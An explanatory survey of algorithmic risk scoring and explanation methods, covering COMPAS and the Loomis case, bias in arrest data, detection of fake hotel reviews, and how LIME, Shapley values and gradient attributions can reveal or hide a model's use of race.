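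Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how COMPAS weighs its inputs. Wisconsin's supreme court disagreed, and Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, did not have to reveal the weights. Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote for the court that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers. He could check those answers and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

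So Loomis could confirm that he had 12 earlier arrests, as the report said, but he couldn't find out what his score would have been with 11, or how much any proxy for race had affected it. A defence expert testified that courts didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The court did limit how judges can use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores has to warn the judge of four things:

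- The developer keeps the weights secret.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.
- Some studies had raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Its users need to keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.

COMPAS is still in use, and outsiders know little more about it than Loomis did. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft evaluation, reports that hundreds of American jurisdictions use it. The New Mexico jail in the study uses it to assign inmates to minimum, medium or maximum security within 72 hours of admission. Severson says the developer has published the variables in each risk scale but still keeps the weights secret. The evaluation examines how well COMPAS works for inmates of different ages and sexes, but its plan doesn't include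 a comparison by race.

### Simple models and lay people

COMPAS does not appear to predict reoffending much better than public alternatives, which makes its secrecy harder to defend. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) summarises a test by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid on 1,000 defendants from the Broward data. Online workers, presumed to have no experience of criminal justice, read a short description of each defendant's sex, age and criminal history, and guessed whether the person would reoffend within two years. Their pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, a difference that could be due to chance. A statistical model using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

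The workers read descriptions of defendants that left out race, yet their errors showed racial disparities like those of COMPAS. When Dressel and Farid also told workers the defendants' race, accuracy did not improve (it was 66.5% when pooled) and the pattern of errors stayed the same, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. Dressel says in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* that the likely reason is that black people are more likely to have prior crimes on their record, so criminal history acts as a proxy for race.

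Equivant objected that the researchers had probably developed and tested the two-input model on the same sample, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. It also argued that matching a crowd's accuracy did not count against COMPAS, since pooled judgments are known to work well.

A larger replication suggests that the original comparison was unusually favorable to people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the original set-up, in which people learned after each guess whether they were right and about half the defendants had a new arrest. The results were almost the same, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. When the task was to predict violent crime, for which only 11% had a new arrest, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without feedback 60%. Predicting that nobody would be arrested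 would also have been right 89% of the time. People also ranked defendants by risk less well than another commercial tool, the LSI-R. But the study supports the idea that a simple public model can match COMPAS, since the team's own model was at least as accurate in both of these tests.

### Does an arrest stand for an offence?

All these accuracy figures are based on arrests, which may capture one group's offences more completely than another's. Ample evidence shows that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop. Many researchers therefore prefer to use arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

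*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this trust in violent arrests is justified. It used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
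| Murder and manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Arrests were more common when the offender was white, the opposite of what the evidence on drugs might suggest. Most of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were black, 54% did. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may be less willing to help the police, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

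The records also leave out crimes that nobody reported, and some arrests may have been of the wrong person. Still, the results make it hard to correct for biased labels with a single adjustment for race. A model trained on arrests for assault might underestimate the risk from black defendants compared with white ones, while a model trained on drug arrests might overestimate it. ProPublica's main analysis counted new arrests for almost any crime, so its data could contain both errors.

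### Should race be an input?

The simplest argument for leaving race out is that two people with the same record should get the same score. Most Americans in the surveys described earlier rejected race as an input, even if it would make predictions more accurate. American legal sources also reject it, and *Predictably unequal*, a paper on medical prediction that discusses COMPAS, notes that using protected characteristics in sentencing may be illegal. If the labels are biased, a model with a race column could also learn to give people higher risk scores for being black.

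Supporters of including race reply that a model without it can misjudge the risk of a whole group. COMPAS in Broward County shows how this can happen with sex. Women were about 19% more likely than otherwise similar men to get a higher-risk score, yet only 47.5% of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe had a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it. Someone who knew the defendant's sex could have made a better prediction from the same score.

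Something similar could happen with race if the same facts mean different things for different groups. Suppose police make an arrest for one in two offences by members of one group and one in four by members of another. Four past arrests then suggest about 8 offences in the first group and 16 in the second, but a model that doesn't use race must treat the two records as equal. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a study of Hispanic defendants, raises the related concern that tools developed mainly on white people may fit minorities less well. Bradley also cites studies in which COMPAS predicted reoffending better for white offenders than for black ones. A model given race as an input could learn separate weights for each group.

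Using race can also help reduce disparities. A court that wanted equal error rates might need a different threshold for each racial group, and it couldn't apply those thresholds without knowing each defendant's race. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) discusses race-conscious sentencing algorithms as a form of affirmative action. The objection is that two defendants with identical records could then get different ratings because of their race, which supporters of race-blind models want to prevent.

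Adding race to a model to improve accuracy could have the opposite effect from adding it to reduce disparities. ProPublica found that black defendants reoffended at higher rates than white defendants in every COMPAS risk category. Its figures imply that black defendants' rate was about 32% higher among those rated low risk and 9% higher among those rated high risk. A model that used both COMPAS category and race to predict new arrests would therefore tend to raise black defendants' scores.

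Whether those higher scores would predict crime more accurately depends on how much of the difference comes from policing, which arrest data alone can't show. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested risk models on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They had records of later arrests but had to simulate the later offences.

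## Why does a detector of fake reviews count the word "Chicago"?

The usual test bed for detecting fake reviews started as a collection of 800 hotel reviews, half of them fake, introduced in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). People can't reliably identify fake reviews by reading them, so Ott, Choi and colleagues commissioned fakes to be sure they were fake. They gathered 20 fake and 20 genuine reviews, all positive, for each of the 20 Chicago hotels with the most reviews on TripAdvisor.

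Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the fake reviews for one dollar each. All of them lived in the United States, and each could write only one review. Each worker saw a hotel's name and website and was told to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering review that seemed to come from a guest. On average, a fake review took eight minutes to write and was 116 words long.

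For the genuine half, the team started with all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They kept five-star reviews in English of at least 150 characters, and dropped those by first-time reviewers, who seemed more likely to be frauds. From the remaining 2,124 they drew 400 that were about as long as the fakes. They chose popular hotels because the owners have less reason to buy a fake when one more review makes little difference. They gave no reason for choosing Chicago.

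Their detector was a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in the review. Using only single words, it was right 88.4% of the time. The best version, which also used word pairs and counts of words in psychological categories, reached 89.8%. The team always tested it on hotels left out of its training data, but those were in Chicago too. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews got 62%, 57% and 53% right, and only the best clearly beat guessing. They were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake.

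The best classifier's list of signs that a review was fake began with "Chicago" and also included "my", "luxury", "experience", "Hilton", "business", "vacation" and "husband". Signs of a genuine review included "on", "location", "floor", "bathroom", "small", "helpful", brackets and dollar signs. Ott and colleagues print two example reviews of a hotel called the James. Only the fake one mentions Chicago, which it does three times.

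In 2013 the team added 800 negative reviews of the same hotels. People judged these slightly more accurately than the positive ones (61% compared with 57%), according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021). Most later experiments use all 1,600 reviews.

### Two readings of the signal

The link between "Chicago" and fake reviews may be a by-product of how the team built the collection. The word could get such a large weight only because every hotel was in Chicago. If the hotels had been spread over 20 cities, few reviews would have mentioned Chicago. The genuine and fake halves of the collection also differ in ways unrelated to honesty. The genuine reviewers had all posted on TripAdvisor before, and they were writing for a page about one particular hotel. The paid writers were following a brief, perhaps with the hotel's website open. They may have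 named the city simply to make clear which hotel they meant, which would make "Chicago" a spurious feature.

The other explanation, from Lai and colleagues, is that people who invent a stay name the city because they lack more specific details. The association of words like "floor" and "bathroom" with genuine reviews fits this explanation, and Ott and colleagues cite psychological research in which liars had trouble making up spatial details. *Using Named Entities for Computer-Automated Verbal Deception Detection* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) found that mentions of specific people, places and times separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones better than chance.

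The evidence that fake reviews lack specific place names is mixed. Vogler and Pearl (2019), in *Using linguistically-defined specific details to detect deception across domains*, counted several kinds of detail in the 1,600 reviews. Genuine reviews contained more numbers, but proper nouns were about equally common in both groups. Fake reviews could still name fewer streets, because "Chicago" and "Michigan Avenue" are both proper nouns and extra mentions of the city could make up the difference. However, in the pair of reviews of the James, the genuine one doesn't name any streets or sights either.

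The two readings lead to different predictions about new cities, but only for the right feature. Suppose there are equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, and 60% of the fake ones and 30% of the genuine ones name the hotel's city (the numbers are invented). A detector that calls a review fake whenever it contains "Chicago" is then right 65% of the time on Chicago hotels. The table shows how it would do on fake and genuine reviews of New York hotels, assuming that none of them mention Chicago.

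| Call a review fake if it... | Chicago hotels | New York, if the link is a by-product | New York, if inventors lack details |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains "Chicago" | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| names the hotel's own city | 65% | 50% | 65% |

Under either reading, the word "Chicago" stops helping to identify fake reviews when the hotels are in New York, so a drop in accuracy there doesn't show which reading is right. The word could even mislead the detector. Lai and colleagues note that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" can be a specific point of comparison, which sounds more like a real traveller.

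If the missing-details reading is right, "Chicago" should also help detect fake reviews of Chicago restaurants, because someone inventing a restaurant review lacks details too. It should help less with reviews of doctors, since patients have less reason to describe places, and it should fail when the person writing a fake hotel review knows the hotel well.

### Other cities, other subjects

In *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, Li, Ott and colleagues (2014) trained a linear classifier on the words in the Chicago hotel reviews and tested it on other reviews.

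| Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New York hotels | 79.9% |
| Chicago restaurants | 78.5% |
| Doctors | 55.0% |

The classifier's accuracy on New York hotels was less than nine points below the 88.4% that Ott and colleagues got on unseen Chicago hotels, so most of its accuracy must come from words other than "Chicago". Its accuracy dropped slightly more on Chicago restaurants, where it could still use the city's name. On doctors it was barely better than guessing, though newer neural networks do considerably better.

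These results fit both readings. Li and colleagues didn't test how accuracy changed when "Chicago" was deleted or replaced with "New York". The fake reviews in all three tests also came from Mechanical Turk, so if naming the city is a habit of crowd workers following a brief, and not of liars in general, it would still show up in the new data.

Li and colleagues' most useful evidence comes from fourteen hotel employees, who each wrote ten fake positive reviews of their own hotel and ten fake negative reviews of their biggest local competitor. The positive reviews were rich in spatial details, as real guests' reviews are, but the negative ones lacked them. The same people wrote both sets of fake reviews, so their knowledge of the hotel seems to have made the difference, although the two sets also differed in tone. This supports the idea that fake reviewers are vague because they lack knowledge.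 It also means that an owner can get around a detector that relies on spatial details by asking the staff to write the reviews. Li and colleagues suggest that exaggerated feeling and heavy use of "I" and "my" may be more robust signs.

Word cues do much worse when the type of text changes. Vogler and Pearl's classifier caught 85% of fake hotel reviews when it was trained and tested on the same mix of reviews, but 60% when it was trained on positive reviews and tested on negative reviews of the same hotels. They also trained a classifier on hotel reviews and job-interview-style answers, then tested it on essays about abortion, the death penalty and best friends. Half of the essays were insincere, and the classifier caught only 19% of those.

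A classifier that used only counts of specific details, such as numbers and descriptive phrases, caught 82% of the insincere essays but also flagged 73% of the sincere ones, so its overall accuracy was a little under 55%. Missing detail may be typical of reviews of invented hotel stays without being a general sign of lying. Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues note in *Domain-independent deception* that researchers have mostly built detectors for one type of deception at a time, such as phishing or fake news.

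### Can people use the highlighted words?

Even if the classifier has found a real pattern, people have to be able to use it. Lai and Tan (2019) tested this in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, using a linear classifier that correctly labeled 87% of 320 reviews it hadn't seen. They recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers for each type of help. Each worker saw three training examples and then judged 20 reviews, with a bonus for every correct answer.

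| Help from the model | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Its answer | 61.9% |
| Its answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Its answer and the ten most heavily weighted words, shaded | 72.5% |
| Its answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Some groups saw highlighted words but not the model's answer. They did only slightly better than people with no help, and even that small gain may have depended on the training examples. One example was a fake review with many highlighted "my"s, and a participant reported looking for more reviews with "my" and "I".

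With highlights alone, readers could see from a dark "Chicago" that the word mattered, but not whether it pointed to a fake or a genuine review, because all the shading was blue to avoid giving away the answer. They could reasonably guess that naming the city is a sign of a real visit. The highlights also didn't explain why the word mattered. A reader who knew why people might name the city could look for other signs of vagueness.

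Highlights had a bigger effect when people also saw the model's answer, but that was partly because highlights made the answer more persuasive. People followed the model 78.7% of the time when its real top words were shaded and 73.4% when random words were shaded. Even random shading made people follow the model significantly more often than the answer alone did. People also followed the model more when told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, than when told nothing about its accuracy. This last effect disappeared when the message added that 50% meant being right 5 times out of 10.

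Lai and colleagues then tried to teach people the patterns in advance. Some participants read guidelines drawn from research papers, for example that genuine reviews are more specific about the layout of the hotel. Others worked through ten reviews with words highlighted in red for fake and green for genuine. The team ran three experiments with 480 people each.

In the first, participants had no help after the tutorial. They scored roughly 60%, as mentioned earlier, and only two of the 480 beat the model. Participants did better with every type of tutorial than with no training, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and for ten randomly chosen examples. Selecting the examples carefully did not improve results further.

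In the second experiment, everyone got a tutorial combining guidelines and examples, and most people also got help with each review. Blue highlights still made no significant difference. Red and green highlights raised accuracy to about 70%, and adding the model's answer, the model's accuracy or the guidelines did not raise it significantly further.

This could mean people had learned to use the patterns, but the colours also nearly give away the model's answer. In the example Lai and colleagues print, seven of the ten coloured words, including "Chicago", are red, and the model's answer is "deceptive". A person could do fairly well by counting red words without understanding any of them, and would then gain little from also seeing the answer.

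The third experiment compared highlights from the linear classifier with highlights from the language model BERT. Training helped people with both, but they did better with the linear classifier's highlights, even though BERT was more accurate (90.9% compared with 86.3%).

In interviews with 16 engineering students, all 12 who had seen the example reviews were confused about why particular coloured words counted, and they invented reasons to help themselves remember. Seven of them relied on memorising or matching words. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". A few worked out the idea behind the guidelines, including one who rejected a review because it offered nothing specific.

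### When common sense is wrong

A reader who sees "Chicago" in red may ignore it, thinking that a city's name has nothing to do with honesty. That is sensible if the link is a by-product of how the reviews were collected. But if people who write fake reviews name the city because they have nothing more specific to say, the reader is ignoring real evidence. With the invented figures above and equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, a review that names its city has a 67% chance of being fake. A reader who ignores the word would put the chance at 50%.

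People in the experiments couldn't score better by getting this right. All the test reviews were about the same 20 Chicago hotels, so anyone who ignored "Chicago" gave up a useful clue, whichever reading is correct. Distrusting the word would help only with reviews of hotels in another city. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that people might be better at correcting a model when new cases differ from its training data, but their study didn't test this.

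Expert knowledge doesn't always help either. Ott and colleagues found that "I" and "my" were among the strongest signs of a fake review, and Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger collection. Both teams suspect that fake reviewers overemphasize their own presence to seem credible. Earlier psychological studies had found that liars say "I" less often, supposedly to distance themselves from the lie, so an expert who knew those studies might have thought that the classifier's weight on "my" had the wrong sign.

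So a reader would need to know how the researchers collected the reviews, and whether the pattern holds elsewhere, to decide whether to trust a highlighted word. The highlighting doesn't show either of these, and the question isn't settled by how strange the word seems or by a plausible story about it.

### Reviews written by language models

People wrote all the fakes in these studies, and the explanation based on missing details assumes a human writer who has never been to the hotel. A language model can easily produce street names and bathroom descriptions without any experience of the hotel. Salminen et al. argue that human fakes contain traces of deliberate persuasion, such as exaggeration and emotional appeals, that computer-generated fakes lack. If so, a detector trained on human fakes may rely on the wrong signs when checking computer-generated ones.

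People can't make up for this by reading more carefully. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that people correctly distinguished machine-written product reviews from real ones only 50.8% of the time. Language models did as badly or worse. People were especially likely to misjudge fake negative reviews. They were also too sceptical of positive reviews, whereas the students in the 2011 study had believed most of the positive reviews they read.

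Word cues may still help detect machine-written reviews. A classifier trained on many labelled examples can find patterns that human readers miss, as the one in 2011 did. But the patterns might be specific to one language model, and a detector that relied on them could fail when fraudsters switched to another. The 2025 study concludes that review sites are open to automated fraud unless they can reliably verify that reviewers bought the product.

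## What do attribution methods compute, and would they show the use of race?

When the detector is a linear classifier, each word in a hotel review has a fixed weight, so the words are easy to colour. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no fixed word weights, so an attribution method has to compute new scores for each prediction, either by running the model on altered inputs or by tracing the model's calculations. The best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values and gradients, and each computes something slightly different.

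### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model with a simple formula that only has to work near one case. To explain why a detector called a review fake, LIME takes these steps:

1. List the words in the review and treat each one as present or absent.
2. Make several thousand copies of the review, each with a random selection of words removed.
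3. Run the detector on every copy and record its answers.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original review and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. Choose a few words, and find the linear formula in those words that best fits the recorded answers, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting more.

The coefficients of the formula are the scores. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of the image instead of removing words.

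The formula may fit the model badly. Suppose a detector gives a review a 90% chance of being fake if it contains both "Chicago" and "my", and 50% otherwise. If all four combinations of the two words count equally, the best linear formula starts at 40% and adds 20 points for each word. It is wrong by 10 points for every combination, and it falsely implies that "Chicago" matters on its own. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest telling users how well the formula fits. They also note that removing pieces of an input can't reveal every pattern. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch of the image is responsible for the label.

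Attribution methods can help people find flaws that a classifier's accuracy doesn't show. In a demonstration of LIME, a model that classified online posts as Christian or atheist was right 94% of the time on held-out data, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist class.

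### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP software around it, with inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Imagine revealing a defendant's details one at a time and noting how the expected output changes at each step. An input's contribution can depend on what is already known, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

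φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Shapley values always add up to the model's output minus its average output. Lundberg and Lee call a version of this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have it, are zero for missing inputs, and never fall for an input whose contribution grows or stays the same when the model changes.

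Twenty inputs have more than a million possible subsets, so the software usually works from a sample of them. One of its approximations is closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients of LIME's linear fit equal the Shapley values under a particular choice of weights, which differs from the one LIME normally uses.

### Gradients

Software can quickly compute a neural network's gradient, which is how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes slightly. Some methods use the gradient itself as the score, and others multiply it by the input's value.

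Gradients fail as attributions when the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for raising the output to 1.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients on the straight path from there to the actual input:

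scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

The choice of baseline can hide the use of race. Suppose a model takes race as an input coded 0 or 1, and the baseline sets every input to 0. For everyone coded 0, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for race, so race gets a score of zero in their explanations even if it is the only input the model uses.

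Two reasonable methods can also disagree about the same prediction. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy certain principles, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new proofs of uniqueness based on different sets of principles.

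### A model that never reads race

Suppose a model receives a defendant's race (R) and whether they have prior arrests (P), each coded 0 or 1. Each is 1 for half of all defendants. The two are correlated, since 80% of defendants with R = 1 have prior arrests, compared with 20% of those with R = 0. The model outputs P, so it flags everyone with prior arrests and never uses race.

Take a defendant with R = 1 and P = 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values must add up to the difference, 0.5. To compute them, we need the model's average output when only this person's race is known. Marginal Shapley values keep R = 1 and draw P from the whole population, which breaks the correlation between the two. Half of all defendants have prior arrests, so the average is 0.5. Conditional Shapley values keep the correlation by drawing P only from people with R = 1, and the average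 is 0.8.

| What is known | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Arrests | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. In the marginal version, revealing race changes nothing in either order, so race gets 0 and arrests get 0.5. In the conditional version, revealing race first raises the average prediction by 0.3, and revealing it after arrests adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives race 0.15 and arrests 0.35, so race gets 30% of the credit even though the model never uses it.

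Now suppose the model outputs R and ignores arrests. The scores swap places.

| The model outputs | Race, marginal | Arrests, marginal | Race, conditional | Arrests, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Race only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

A conditional score of 0.15 for race therefore doesn't mean that the model relies on race. If the correlation were perfect, both inputs would get 0.25 whichever one the model used, so conditional scores couldn't distinguish the two models. A marginal score is easier to interpret because it is always zero for race if changing race wouldn't change anyone's prediction. A nonzero score that isn't due to sampling error therefore proves that the model relies on race for some combination of inputs.

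### Which version is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they approximated these averages by assuming that the inputs were independent, which produces the marginal version. This led to a dispute over whether the marginal version is a flawed approximation or the correct definition.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argued that the right way to find out what race does inside a program is to set it by hand and leave the other inputs alone, as in an experiment. The paper's reason was that a program's inputs are the causes of its output, however they are related in the outside world. It was written partly to discourage attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates.

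The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. For example, breaking the correlation between age and years in prison could produce a 19-year-old who has served 15 years. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model was not trained on such cases, yet its outputs for them affect the explanations of real ones. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on unrealistic ones.

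Conditional values avoid impossible combinations of inputs, but they require a model of how all the inputs relate to each other, which may be wrong. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that they are highly sensitive to sparse data, and data may be sparse because few defendants share the same age, charge and record. They also depend on which columns the auditor includes. Suppose a model outputs race, and race is the only column. For a person with R = 1, race gets a score of 0.5. If the auditor adds a permitted input that matches race perfectly, each of the two gets 0.25, though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of one model could reach different results for this reason.

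Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal and conditional values suit different questions. Someone refused a loan, for example, wants to know what the bank's model responds to. The team trained a model on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional values, and then replaced the top features with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the marginal ranking, because conditional values had given credit to features that the model barely used.

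A biologist looking for genes that affect drug response wants to understand the biology rather than one particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tended to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values spread credit among the genes in each group and revealed more of the 40.

Marginal values are suited to asking whether changing a defendant's race would change the rating, because that question is about the model. If the question is whether knowing someone's race would help predict their rating, conditional values are the better fit. An auditor may well want to answer both questions.

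*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes using causal knowledge to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose race affects arrests, for example through policing, and not the other way round. Then only the order with race first counts. For the model that outputs arrests, race gets 0.3 and arrests get 0.2. For the model that outputs race, race gets 0.5 and arrests get nothing. This method distinguishes the two models, but it depends on a causal assumption that people may dispute.

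Researchers haven't settled on one version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends both and notes that marginal values are much simpler to estimate. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting them. If a bar chart shows a small value for race but doesn't state which version was used, it could be either.

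### Deleting the race column

Suppose the developers delete race from the inputs and keep the model that outputs arrests. Arrests are now the only input, so they get a score of 0.5 for everyone who has them and −0.5 for everyone else. Every flagged defendant gets the same explanation, whatever their race, and that explanation doesn't show that the model flags 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

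The explanation is accurate, since the model does use only arrests. But it can't show how arrests relate to race.

Someone who still has data on race can include it in the explanation without giving it to the model. Chen and colleagues did this with body mass index, for a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received credit under the conditional version because it correlates with waist size and the other inputs. Race would likewise receive its 0.15 again in the arrests example. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect hidden use of a sensitive attribute, though they add that checking correlations would also work.

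### Methods that look for proxies

Several methods look for proxies more directly. All of them need data on the protected attribute, even if the model doesn't.

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) measures how much a model's accuracy depends on information about race from any source. The usual test replaces race with random noise, which has no effect if race isn't an input. The paper's method alters all the other inputs until none of them individually reveals race, while changing the data as little as possible. Suppose someone in group A with more arrests than 90% of their group has 8 arrests, while someone at the same rank in group B has 4. The method gives both people 6. It does the same at every other rank, so the two groups end up with the same distribution of arrests. The auditor then runs the original model on the altered data and measures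 how much its accuracy falls.

In the arrests example, the method would alter 30% of the records so that 50% of each group had prior arrests. Suppose the model was originally correct for 70% of people, regardless of their race and record. It is still correct for 70% of people with unaltered records, but for only 30% of those with altered ones. Its overall accuracy falls to 58%, so race has an indirect influence of 12 percentage points.

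The auditor doesn't need to see inside the model or retrain it. But the method treats inputs one at a time, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it may not remove all information about race, since a combination of inputs could still reveal it. It can also miss a proxy that doesn't help accuracy. If the model in the example had flagged the same people but been right only half the time, altering the records would not have lowered its accuracy.

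Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model for a step that acts as a proxy. They compare four ways a bank might decide on home loans:

- It uses the applicant's race.
- It uses postcodes to separate mostly white areas from mostly black ones.
- It favours a set of postcodes that, taken together, has no association with race.
- It separates white areas from black ones, but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and probably won't accept.

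In the last two cases, loan offers don't correlate with race, so both would pass a check on outcomes. But in the second of these, the bank works out whether the applicant lives in a white area and acts on the answer. Datta and colleagues call this proxy use, which requires an intermediate result that is strongly associated with race and influences the output.

The association has to hold in both directions, so that the result predicts race and race predicts the result. With enough inputs, some combination will nearly always predict race, so a ban on everything that predicts it would rule out most models. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper, replaces the requirement of a perfect association with degrees of association, and also measures how strongly the result affects the output. It reports that its method finds more proxy uses than a simpler procedure that only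 removes inputs associated with the protected attribute.

The auditor needs the model's code for this method. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet a set of requirements they consider natural. Outsiders therefore couldn't apply the method to COMPAS, whose weights are secret. Someone also has to judge whether each proxy use is acceptable. In the arrests example, the method could identify prior arrests as a proxy for race, but it can't determine whether a court should be allowed to consider them.

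### Explaining a gap between groups

Shapley values add up to a prediction, so their averages over a group add up to the group's average prediction. An auditor can therefore divide the gap between two groups' average predictions among the inputs. Suppose a risk score adds 4 points for each prior arrest and 10 for being unemployed. Group A averages 3 arrests and has 40% unemployment, while group B averages 2 arrests and has 20%. The average scores differ by 6 points. Marginal Shapley values assign 4 of those points to arrests and 2 to unemployment.

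This shows the auditor which inputs to examine, but the dispute over correlated inputs affects this result too. In the model that outputs arrests, the gap in average output is 0.6. Marginal values assign all of it to arrests. Conditional values that include race assign 0.3 to race and 0.3 to arrests, but this split doesn't mean that half of the gap is discrimination.

Dividing the gap only works when there is one, and a model might penalise a group through one input while favouring it by the same amount through another. The doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test for this called the Equal Treatment Inspector. The auditor computes Shapley values for many people, then trains a second model to predict each person's protected attribute from those values alone. If the second model beats chance, the inputs' contributions to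 the first model's predictions differ between groups.

Suppose a score adds one point for fact X and one for fact Y. X is true of 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and Y is true of 20% of group A and 80% of group B. If X and Y are independent within each group, both groups have the same distribution of scores. But each fact gets a Shapley value of 0.5 when it is true and −0.5 when it isn't, and a person with a positive value for X and a negative one for Y is 16 times as likely to come from group A as from group B. An inspector who sees these values can guess the group correctly 80% of the time.

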